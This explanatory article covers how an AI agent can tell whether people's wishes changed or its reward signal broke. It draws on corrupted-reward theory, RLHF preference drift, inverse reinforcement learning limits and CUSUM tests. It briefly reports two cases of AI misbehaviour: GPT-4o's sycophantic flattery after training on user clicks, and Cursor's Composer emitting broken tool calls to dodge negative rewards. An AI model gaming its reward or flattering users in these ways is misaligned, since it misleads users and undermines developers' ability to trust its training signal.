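# How to Detect That an Objective Has Changed Rather Than the Environment

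## What can change when an agent's reward falls

An artificial agent that learns from rewards or human judgments needs to know how the world responds to its actions and what the people it serves want. Either kind of knowledge can go out of date. Often the agent detects only that its results have got worse, which could mean that the environment has changed, that people now want something else, or that the signal conveying their wishes has broken down. Statisticians, roboticists and developers of language models have all worked on telling these cases apart, because each calls for a different response.

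For example, a robot carries parcels from the front door to a desk, which it reaches on 90% of its trips. On 80% of those arrivals, its owner likes the delivery and presses an approval button. The robot earns a reward only when it reaches the desk and the owner presses the button, so it earns one on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of trips, until the rate falls to 54%.

Any of four changes could reduce the robot's reward rate to 54%. Someone may have waxed the hallway floor, so that the robot slips more often and reaches the desk on only 67.5% of trips, while the owner still approves of 80% of arrivals (0.675 × 0.8 = 54%). The robot may still reach the desk on 90% of trips, but the owner's taste has changed and she approves of only 60% of arrivals (0.9 × 0.6 = 54%). A worn contact in the button may be losing a quarter of her presses, so that she still approves of 80% of arrivals but the robot receives approval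 for only 60%. Or the owner may have gone away, and her brother, who approves of 60% of deliveries, now presses the button.

| Cause | Trips that reach the desk | Arrivals the owner likes | Arrivals with a recorded approval | Trips that earn a reward | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the fall) | 90% | 80% | 80% | 72% | None |
| Slippery floor | 67.5% | 80% | 80% | 54% | Relearn the route |
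| Changed taste | 90% | 60% | 60% | 54% | Relearn the goal |
| Faulty button | 90% | 80% | 60% | 54% | Repair the button |
| Another rater | 90% | 80% | 60% | 54% | Find out whose approval counts |

A robot that logs its arrivals can identify the slippery floor, because that is the only case in which the first column changes. The changed taste, the faulty button and the new rater all produce the same log. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains a theorem which implies that, without further information, a changed taste and a faulty button can remain indistinguishable however many trips the robot makes.

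### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the floor has been waxed, the robot should keep its goal and try a drier route or a slower gait. If the owner's taste has changed, the route is fine, but the approvals the robot received earlier are now bad evidence of what the owner wants. In their survey of agents that adapt to change without retraining, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) note that behaviour that used to be good becomes a wrong demonstration after a shift in reward or preference. If the button is faulty, the robot has nothing to learn, and somebody should replace the contact.

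Suppose the robot could also leave parcels on a side table, and the owner approved of this 70% of the time when the robot last tried it. The desk is better, at 80%. Once the button starts losing a quarter of all presses, the desk's recorded approval drops to 60%. A robot that mistakes this drop for a change in the owner's taste will switch to the side table because of its old 70% rating, and the owner's true approval will fall from 80% to 70%. Trying both places again would have prevented this, since the faulty button would have recorded 60% for the desk and 52.5% for the table. But if the button lost presses only for deliveries to the desk, even a new trial would wrongly favour the table.

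The household can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the owner's taste has changed but the household blames the button, it will replace a working button while the robot keeps making deliveries, 40% of which she dislikes.

Developers can misread feedback even when it is favourable. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company launched it. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that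 the user feedback had probably amplified the problem. The clicks may have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment, but they were a poor guide to what the company wanted the model to do.

### States, rewards and the channel between

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, describe tasks like the robot's as Markov decision processes. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the robot and the parcel and the condition of the floor, and the agent chooses an action. The dynamics are the probabilities that this action leads from the current state to each possible next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions,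 and learning consists of finding a policy with a high expected total reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the agent earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. An open window would change the dynamics, and an occupant who now prefers 65°F would change the reward function. A thermometer that reads five degrees too low would change neither, but a room at 70°F would stop earning the reward because it would register as 65°F.

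The standard definition has no place for the bad thermometer, because it assumes that the agent receives the true reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a corruption function, which I write here as C:

observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s)

In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into the maximum in that state and leaves it unchanged in states where the sensor works. The delivery robot's button loses presses at random, so its C would have to be a set of probabilities. The feedback channel is whatever carries the true reward to the agent, whether a sensor, a button, a human rater or a learned model.

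In these terms, the waxed floor is a change in the dynamics, the owner's new taste is a change in the true reward function, and the worn contact is a fault in the feedback channel. The brother is harder to classify. If the robot works for the owner alone, he is a faulty channel for her wishes, but if it works for whoever is at home, the true reward function has changed. A mild form of this problem already arises with home robots. Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, built a reminder robot that needed each household to specify which family members a reminder was for.

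A reward channel can fail even when every part works. Xu and colleagues also note that families generally begin to interact less with a robot soon after it arrives. The robot's log looks the same whether an owner disapproves or has just stopped bothering to press the button.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar gap in this training. At one stage, their system discarded every example with an invalid tool call, which is a malformed request to do something like read a file or run a command. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so the model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This could happen without any change in the users' wishes or the programming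 tasks. The engineers repaired the channel by counting broken calls as failures.

### Learning from human preferences

People can't rate every sentence a chatbot writes, so developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lambert's outline, they first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model that predicts those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. The reward model is usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and calculates the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability the same. A difference of 1.39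 means that people choose A 80% of the time, and if the difference shrinks to 0.41, they choose it 60% of the time.

The same ambiguity arises here as with the robot. When the share of votes for A falls from 80% to 60%, people may have come to like B better. But the share would also be 60% if people still preferred A 80% of the time and two thirds of the recorded votes were random clicks (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 50%). The dynamics matter less than they do for a robot because, in standard RLHF, a response does not determine the next prompt. The nearest counterpart to a waxed floor is a change in the prompts that people send.

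Ordinary RLHF assumes that preferences don't change over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that preferences can shift because of new information, social influence or a change in who answers the questions. They add that a training method that ignores time treats the shift as noise and gives outdated preferences the same weight as recent ones.

Even a single rater's judgments may change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the same person judges differently under sustained strain, and they model Bradley-Terry scores as depending on the rater's state. If many raters work under the same bad conditions, their judgments may shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shift. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. It does show that a changed preference can be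 hard to distinguish from faulty reporting, because a tired rater reports a real preference, though perhaps not the one the developers wanted to record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it.

### Abrupt change and gradual drift

In statistics, a change point is the moment when the process that generates the data changes abruptly, as when the floor is waxed overnight. A wearing button contact changes more slowly. It might lose one more press in every hundred each week and take 25 weeks to reach the same state. Research on concept drift studies predictive models whose data change over time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) separates sudden change from gradual drift, in which old and new patterns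 alternate for a while, and from incremental drift, which passes through mixtures of the two. The drift is gradual if an owner wants parcels on the left of the desk on more and more days, and incremental if her favourite spot moves left by a centimetre a week. Old patterns can also return, as when she wants the desk clear every December.

The pattern of a change over time affects what the agent should do with its old data. The agent should discard the data quickly after a lasting abrupt change, but keep them if the pattern recurs. The pattern is much weaker evidence about the cause, because different causes can produce the same pattern. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives both the change in consumer behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic and a quick equipment failure as examples of sudden drift. Gradual changes can also have different causes, since a person's taste can fade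 as slowly as an electrical contact wears out.

### Three questions for the evidence

Anyone who concludes that an agent's objective has changed has to determine whether anything changed, what changed, and whether the agent should follow the change. Lu and colleagues divide the study of concept drift similarly, into detection (whether drift has occurred), understanding (when, how and where it occurred) and adaptation (how to react to it).

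Chance alone can lower the observed reward rate. Over ten trips, a robot whose true rate is still 72% would earn five rewards or fewer about 12% of the time, so a monitor needs more trips before it can raise an alarm with any confidence. The rate can also stay steady when both the environment and the objective have changed. If new wheels raise the robot's arrivals to 96% while the owner's approval slips to 75%, the reward rate, which is the product of the two, is still 72%. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) shows that a change in the dynamics can also go unobserved by an agent whose current policy never uses the affected part.

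Finding the cause requires more than the reward rate. Lu and colleagues split the data into the situations a model meets, P(X), and the labels that go with each situation, P(y|X). For the robot, X is whether the parcel reached the desk and y is whether the system recorded an approval. The waxed floor changes P(X). The changed taste, the faulty button and the new rater all change P(y|X) by the same amount, so the split separates the floor from these three causes but can't distinguish them from one another. Run and Ding call a case "latent and confounded" when several explanations fit the same observations, and say the agent must then keep the competing hypotheses open.

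After an agent correctly diagnoses why its reward fell, it must still decide how to respond. In concept-drift research, the goal is to predict the labels, so a model that no longer predicts them well should normally be updated. An agent that serves people cannot rely on that rule. If the owner has bought a second monitor and needs the left of her desk clear, the robot should adopt her new preference. If she approves of less after a bad night's sleep, it might do better to wait a day. If her brother is the one who dislikes the deliveries, the right response depends on whether the robot works for him, which it cannot determine by counting button presses.

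## When the data cannot tell a changed objective from a faulty signal

The robot's log can show that recorded approval has fallen from 80% to 60% of arrivals, and roughly when, but not whether the owner's taste changed or the button began failing to record some presses. More trips don't help, and a short proof shows why.

Imagine two households. In one, the owner now likes only 60% of arrivals at the desk, and the button records every press. In the other, she still likes 80%, but the button loses each press with a probability of one quarter. Both robots follow the same policy, which can be any policy, and their logs are identical when the change happens, so they choose each action with the same probability. The floors are also identical, so both robots are equally likely to reach the desk. An arrival then produces a recorded approval with probability 60% in the first household and 80% × 75%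 = 60% in the second. After one trip, every possible log is therefore as probable in one household as in the other, and the same reasoning applies to every later trip.

A statistical test uses only the log, so if it attributes the change to the owner's taste 90% of the time in the first household, it will also do so 90% of the time in the second, where that conclusion is wrong. Using Bayes' rule does not solve this problem. A robot that initially considers a change of taste three times as likely as a broken button will still consider it three times as likely after a million trips.

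Even if the robot also delivers to the side table, it can't tell whether the button is faulty or the owner's taste has changed. The faulty button would lower the table's recorded approval from 70% to 52.5%, but so would a change in taste that made the owner like everything three quarters as often as before. The robot might reject such a uniform change as a strange coincidence, but it would then be relying on an assumption about how tastes change that it can't confirm from the log.

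### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved a much more general result. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C to an ordinary Markov decision process. In state s, the true reward is R(s), which lies between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C(s, R(s)) and knows neither R nor C. They measure performance by regret, which is how much more true reward the agent could expect if it knew which world it was in.

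The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which good outcomes are bad and the signal is reversed to match:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The agent observes the same reward in both worlds, because C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)). Any policy therefore behaves identically in the two worlds.

Suppose a policy can expect a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. Each state's two true rewards add up to 1, so the policy can expect t − G in the mirrored world. Let M be the most that any policy could expect in the original world and m the least. The best policy in the mirrored world is the one that was worst in the original, and it earns t − m. The regrets are therefore:

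original world: M − G

mirrored world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. We can choose the original world to be the one where M − m is largest. That gap is the greatest regret any policy could have in any world, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum.

Suppose a parcel is worth 1 on the desk and 0 anywhere else, and the robot makes 100 trips. It earns 90 if it always heads for the desk and 0 if it leaves every parcel at the front door. In the mirrored world, these policies earn 10 and 100. A robot that always heads for the desk has a regret of 0 in the first world and 90 in the mirrored one. If it tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the desk and the front door, its regret is 45 in both worlds, and no policy can get below 45 in both.

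The theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one, so the result is not surprising. They take the result as a reason to state exactly how the two rewards are related.

Some restrictions that sound strong are not enough. In another theorem by Everitt and colleagues, the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. It can also reach any state and stay there. There is still a class of worlds where a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward can lose 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss can reach 0.99 out of a possible 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best to it, but the class contains another world with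 identical observations in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless.

An agent can limit this damage without identifying the corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that picks at random among the many states with a high observed reward, instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this agent's average loss per step is at most about 0.06 in the same kind of easy environment.

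### When the change happens partway through

In this theorem, R and C are unknown but fixed. Everitt and colleagues do not analyse changes in R or C, but their argument extends to such changes.

Suppose the robot's feedback was perfect until last night, so it knows exactly what the owner used to like. This morning, every observed reward is reversed. Either her taste has reversed, or somebody has crossed the wires of the "approve" and "disapprove" buttons. Both explanations predict the same log before and after the change. For the trips after the change, the two possible true reward functions again add up to 1 in every state, so the regrets again add up to M − m. The robot can work out which night the change happened, but it can't work out what to do now, even though it knows the owner's old taste perfectly.

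The robot loses less when the change is less extreme. Suppose recorded approval has dropped to 60% at the desk and stayed at 70% at the side table. If the owner's taste has changed, each delivery to the desk loses 10 percentage points of approval. If the button is missing presses only at the desk, where she still likes 80% of deliveries, each delivery to the table loses 10 points. Whatever the robot does, it loses at least 5 points per delivery on average in one of the two cases.

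### Rewards that change while the best policy stays the same

An observed reward can also change when nobody wants anything different. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a way of doing this that never changes which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

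F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent waits for it.

To see why this works, suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0 at the front door, 2 in the hallway, 4 in the study, 6 at the desk and 0 again when the trip ends. The robot receives an extra 2 for each move towards the desk and loses 6 when the trip ends, so the additions cancel. They also cancel if it wanders back and forth, because it loses 2 whenever it steps back. Every move has a new reward, but every complete trip has the same total as before. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

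A monitor that compares the rewards for individual moves before and after shaping would raise an alarm, even though the robot should keep behaving exactly as before. Reward models used to train chatbots can cause the same false alarm. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so a monitor should compare the score differences between responses to the same prompt rather than the scores themselves.

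Shaping also limits what a robot can learn by watching its owner carry parcels herself. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the dynamics are fixed and that the person is "soft-optimal", meaning that she favours better actions but takes every available action some of the time. They prove that a change in her reward function leaves her behaviour the same if and only if it consists of shaping, changes to situations she cannot reach, or both.

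More demonstrations don't remove this ambiguity. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error ignores changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour, which demonstrations cannot reveal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can separate them.

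Researchers often deal with this by adopting a convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation constraint, which selects one reward function from all those that produce the same behaviour. A monitor could apply the same constraint before and after a suspected change, so that shaping alone would not set off an alarm. The constraint makes the two reward estimates comparable, but it adds no information about what the person wants.

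A robot can learn more about its owner's objective by watching her in several environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general explanation of why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. When rewards depend on the state and the action, whether two reward functions lead to the same behaviour depends on the dynamics. Two that are equivalent on a dry floor may lead to different behaviour on a waxed one. Watching the owner before and after somebody waxes the floor could therefore help the robot tell them apart, as long as her objective doesn't change in the meantime.

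### What a person wants and how she plans

These results assume that the robot knows how the owner turns her wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

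"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For any policy the robot observes, some planner produces it no matter what reward function that planner receives. Someone who always carries parcels to the desk might love having them there and plan well, or hate it and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. In general, if planner p and reward R explain her behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reward −R.

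Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would lead the robot to favour absurd ones, such as one in which she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and turning that behaviour into an absurd pair takes only a little extra code. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each of a person's many biases.

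Their result applies even if the robot can already predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. It also extends to changes over time, which they don't discuss. Suppose the owner used to carry parcels to the desk and now takes them to the side table. She may want something new, or she may want what she always wanted but have become forgetful or wrongly believe that the desk is wet. Any new behaviour is consistent with some new planner and an unchanged reward function.

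Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and only a player with the last two tens could beat her. Her opponent, Bob, is betting as if he had them, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She would make the same call in pursuit of opposite goals. Seeing her reasoning might show which goal she has, but only if we knew what its parts stood for.

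In real life, people would watch Alice play other hands, for instance when she already knew Bob's cards, and would soon form an opinion. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't supply these beliefs, so designers have to build them in. This seems less hopeless than the theorem implies, because even a modest assumption such as "her planning has not changed since last month" would let the robot attribute new behaviour to a new goal, although it would be wrong whenever she was tired or misinformed. Some robots guard against this by checking how well any goal they know of explains a person's actions.

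### Changes in places the agent never goes

If the owner changes her mind about the side table while the robot delivers only to the desk, the robot's log will not show the change. Nguyen and Huynh proved that a change in dynamics can go undetected in the same way. They call a change "dormant" if the agent's current policy produces the same distribution of observations with or without it, as when a robot's motor weakens but its current task never uses that motor.

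In their proof, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. If the change affects only state-action pairs that the policy never reaches, every factor that occurs is the same as before, and so is the product. No statistic calculated from such data can therefore detect the change.

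The same argument applies to rewards. Each step gets another factor, the probability of the observed reward given the state and the action. If the owner has changed their opinion only of the table, and the robot never goes there, all the factors that occur are again unchanged. This holds even if the robot uses past rewards to choose its actions, since those rewards have the same distribution too.

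Occasional deliveries to the table help only a little. Until the first one, the robot's log has the same distribution whether or not the owner has changed her mind. So if the robot has a 10% chance of delivering anything to the table this month, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate has at most a 15% chance of detecting the change.

### What restores the distinction

The observed reward, C(s, R(s)), depends on two unknowns, C and R. To separate them, the agent needs a case where it already knows one, or several observations of the same true reward through different channels.

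Everitt and colleagues begin with safe states, such as being back in the laboratory, where the designers have made sure that the observed reward equals the true one. A safe state is little help by itself, because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, so it can't learn from approval in the laboratory whether the reward it observes for deliveries at home is correct.

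They therefore propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another state. The owner could visit the laboratory and judge a video of the robot's deliveries at home, using a button that an engineer has just tested. If she likes 60% of them, her taste has changed, but if she likes 80%, the button at home is losing presses. This test works only if the engineer is right about the button and the owner judges the video as she would judge the deliveries in person.

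Decoupled feedback can work even without a safe state. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only one of the four possibilities, namely that the true rewards are 1 and 0. Now suppose the agent can observe both rewards from either state, and sees 0 and 1 from both. These observations could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can be sure the true rewards are 0 and 1.

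Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With that many states, at most q observations can be wrong, so the majority is right. With one possible fault, the household would need three channels, such as the button, a tablet in the kitchen and the owner's phone. Rates of 60%, 80% and 80% would suggest that the button is faulty, while 60% on all three would suggest that her taste has changed.

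This requires that errors depend on where the feedback comes from, not on what it is about. That assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor, but it fails if the owner is exhausted and misjudges deliveries on all three devices. Everitt and colleagues accept that such human error needs a different analysis. Their guarantee is also very weak in practice. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and the bound on its expected learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to travel between states. For 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps. A sensible agent would be much faster, but learning the reward function may still take a long time even when the data can identify it.

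To detect a change in a place it never visits, an agent needs to test actively, by deliberately doing something it would not otherwise do. Nguyen and Huynh tried this on six simulated robots with a weakened motor. Their method chooses short test movements that each exercise one motor, then compares the response with what a healthy motor and a weakened one would produce. It detected 99.5% of the faults in a swimming robot, 75% in a running one and 16.5% in a humanoid, while randomly chosen tests detected 99%, 8.5% and 3.5%. Active tests can therefore miss faults, and the choice of tests can greatly affect how many they detect.

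These experiments concerned motors. To test for a change in rewards, the delivery robot would occasionally leave a parcel on the side table and see how the owner reacted. It would need to know which places were worth trying, and the trials would have to be harmless. The approval button would also have to work, because a test can show that recorded approval of the table has dropped but not why.

### Fixed references

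A fixed reference is an item whose true reward is known not to have changed. Suppose the owner approves of every delivery of her prescription medicine and presses the button each time. If recorded approval of other parcels has fallen because her taste changed, recorded approval of the medicine will stay at 100%. It will drop to 75% if the button is failing to record a quarter of all presses.

The reference can also reveal a mixture of causes. The recorded approval rate for the medicine is the share of presses that get through. Dividing the recorded approval rate for other parcels by that share gives the owner's true approval rate for them.

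| Recorded approval of medicine | Recorded approval of other parcels | True approval of other parcels | Cause of the fall from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% ÷ 1.00 = 60% | Changed taste |
| 75% | 60% | 60% ÷ 0.75 = 80% | Faulty button |
| 90% | 60% | 60% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 67% | Both |

The robot doesn't need many deliveries of medicine to distinguish a pure change of taste from a button that loses a quarter of presses. A single missing approval rules out a working button. If all the approvals arrive, the evidence builds up more slowly, because a faulty button would still record 10 presses out of 10 about 5.6% of the time and 17 out of 17 less than 1% of the time. The household could get the same evidence in a minute by pressing the button 17 times and counting. Feedback from thousands of strangers can't be tested this way, so references are more valuable there. For example, votes on a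 chatbot that its developers haven't changed can serve as a reference for votes on other chatbots.

The method assumes that the owner's true approval of the medicine has stayed the same. If she has recovered and no longer wants it, the robot will wrongly conclude that a working button is faulty. The method also assumes that the channel reports approval of the reference as reliably as approval of anything else. A button that fails only at the desk will pass the test if the robot takes the medicine to the bedside table. A working button will also pass if the owner, bored with the robot, presses it only for medicine.

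A household could use several references, such as medicine, spare keys and the post. If recorded approval of all three drops by a quarter, a faulty button is a much more plausible explanation than people changing their minds about all three at once. But this again depends on an assumption about how tastes change, since a general loss of enthusiasm would produce the same drop.

References also have to suit the suspected cause. If the owner's brother has taken over the button, he may approve of every delivery of medicine too. The approval rate for medicine would then stay at 100%, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the owner's taste had changed. To detect the brother, the robot would need an item that he and the owner are known to disagree about.

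## Statistical tests for a change in rewards or preferences

A robot needs to make sure that a fall in approval isn't just bad luck before looking for its cause. An owner who likes 80% of deliveries will still dislike three in a row about once every 155 deliveries, so raising an alarm each time would soon annoy the household. But if the robot waited for ten in a row, it would take nearly 16,000 deliveries, on average, to detect that her approval had fallen to 60%.

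Both rules work badly because they use only the latest few deliveries. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that make better use of the record. Every such method has to balance the detection delay, which is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, against the average time between false alarms.

### CUSUM

The best-known method is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It assumes that we know the probability of each observation before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. Each observation x then gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

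ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

The score is positive if the observation is more probable after the change and negative if less probable. Suppose the robot is testing for a fall in approval from 80% to 60% of completed deliveries. A missing approval is twice as probable after the change (40% against 20%), so its score is ln 2 = 0.693. A recorded approval is three quarters as probable (60% against 80%), so its score is ln 0.75 = −0.288.

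The robot keeps a running total W of these scores, but never lets it fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Two missing approvals in a row take W from 0 to 1.39. The next four approvals bring it down to 0.24, and a fifth resets it to zero.

Without the reset, the total would tend to keep falling during normal deliveries. The average score before the change is −0.092, so after 1,000 normal deliveries the total would be around −92. If her approval then fell to 60%, the robot would need almost 900 more deliveries just to get back to zero. Resetting also gives the robot an estimate of when the change happened, which is the last time W was zero before the alarm.

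A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th measurement, a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM detects the change 60 measurements later with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1 it raises a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

### How long detection takes

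After the change, W climbs by an average amount per observation that statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

The sum runs over all possible observations. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the fall in approval from 80% to 60%, it is 0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.105.

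Suppose we want an average of at least A observations between false alarms. Setting the threshold to ln A is enough to ensure this, and W then needs about ln A / D observations to reach it:

detection delay ≈ ln A / D(f₁‖f₀)

For one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln A is 9.21. The robot could monitor its rewards, the approval of its completed deliveries, or its arrivals at the desk:

| What the robot monitors | Before | After | Divergence | Approximate delay | Causes it can detect |
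|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on all trips | 72% | 54% | 0.073 | 126 trips | All four |
| Approval of completed deliveries | 80% | 60% | 0.105 | 88 deliveries (98 trips) | Changed taste, faulty button, another rater |
| Arrivals at the desk | 90% | 67.5% | 0.189 | 49 trips | Slippery floor |

Rewards are the slowest signal because they mix two kinds of failure. When the owner's taste changes, the robot slips as often as before, and these unrewarded trips dilute the evidence. Monitoring approval of completed deliveries saves 28 trips and also rules out the slippery floor, which doesn't affect what the owner thinks of parcels that reach the desk. (This assumes that the slips don't make the parcels late or damage them.)

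The formula is accurate when false alarms are very rare, but here it overestimates the delay because a threshold of 9.21 makes false alarms rarer than one in 10,000. A lower threshold that gives exactly that rate would cut the delay to roughly 75 trips for rewards and 60 for approval.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of A, tolerating many more false alarms doesn't shorten it much. A household that accepted one false alarm per 100 trips instead of one per 10,000 would only halve the delay for rewards, from 126 trips to 63. The size of the change matters more. If approval fell to 70% instead of 60%, the divergence would be 0.028 and the delay would rise from 88 deliveries to 327.

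As Xie and colleagues explain, no method can do substantially better than ln A / D when false alarms are rare. A robot that knows both approval rates therefore can't save much time with a cleverer test, but it can by monitoring something that the change affects more strongly.

### When the new rate is unknown

Usually the robot doesn't know how far approval will fall. A CUSUM designed for a fall to 60% works well for larger falls, but W tends to climb only if the true rate is below about 71%. If approval fell to 75%, the average score would still be negative, and the robot would raise an alarm only after a chance run of disapprovals. If approval rose to 90%, W would stay near zero even though the owner's taste had changed.

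A generalized likelihood ratio test solves this problem by estimating the new rate from the data. For every delivery at which the change might have happened, the robot calculates the share q of later deliveries that earned an approval, and treats q as the new rate. If there have been n deliveries since then, the evidence for a change at that point is:

n × D(q‖0.8) = n × [q ln(q / 0.8) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.2)]

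The robot uses the starting point that gives the highest value. If the owner approved of 10 of the last 25 deliveries, the evidence is 25 × 0.382 = 9.5, whereas the CUSUM designed for 60% would have added 7.5. The test also detects rises in the approval rate. However, choosing the best-fitting rate makes chance runs look more like changes, so the test needs a somewhat higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

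This flexibility requires more computation than CUSUM, which stores only one number. The generalized test generally has to re-examine every possible starting point after each observation, though in practice it often considers only a recent window. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes simpler procedures that score each observation using an estimate of the new rate based on earlier observations. It also reports that the generalized test has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare.

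The old rate may be uncertain too. If the robot estimates that the owner used to approve of 80% of deliveries, but the true figure was 77%, it may eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (2022) presents a family of tests that guarantee a chosen average time to a false alarm. These tests don't require independent observations or exact distributions before or after the change. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives a learning agent a simpler version of CUSUM that needs only the mean and standard deviation of the agent's earlier rewards.

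### Tracking the time since the last change

Bayesian methods calculate the probability that a change has happened. In a procedure developed by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, the robot might assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change before each delivery. It adds this chance to its probability that the change has already happened, then updates the result with Bayes' rule. A missing approval doubles the odds of a change, and a recorded approval multiplies them by 0.75. The robot raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold. If the assumptions are right, this procedure has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

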